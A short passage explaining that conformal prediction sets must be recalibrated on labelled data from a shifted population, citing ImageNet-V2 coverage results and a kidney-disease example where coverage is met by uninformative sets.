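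The dependable remedy is to collect labelled examples from the new population and use them to calculate a new cut-off. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for the nine ImageNet networks on ImageNet-V2. Coverage returned to between 89.8% and 90.1% with the regularised score. ResNet152's average set grew from 2.1 to 5.7 labels.

A new cut-off does not improve the classifier. The five kidney models ranked the Boston patients about as well as chance. Sets that carry no information about individual patients can reach 90% coverage there by including "no disease" for everyone, which covers 76% of patients, and adding "disease" for a random 58%. These sets contain an average of about 1.6 of the two possible labels.
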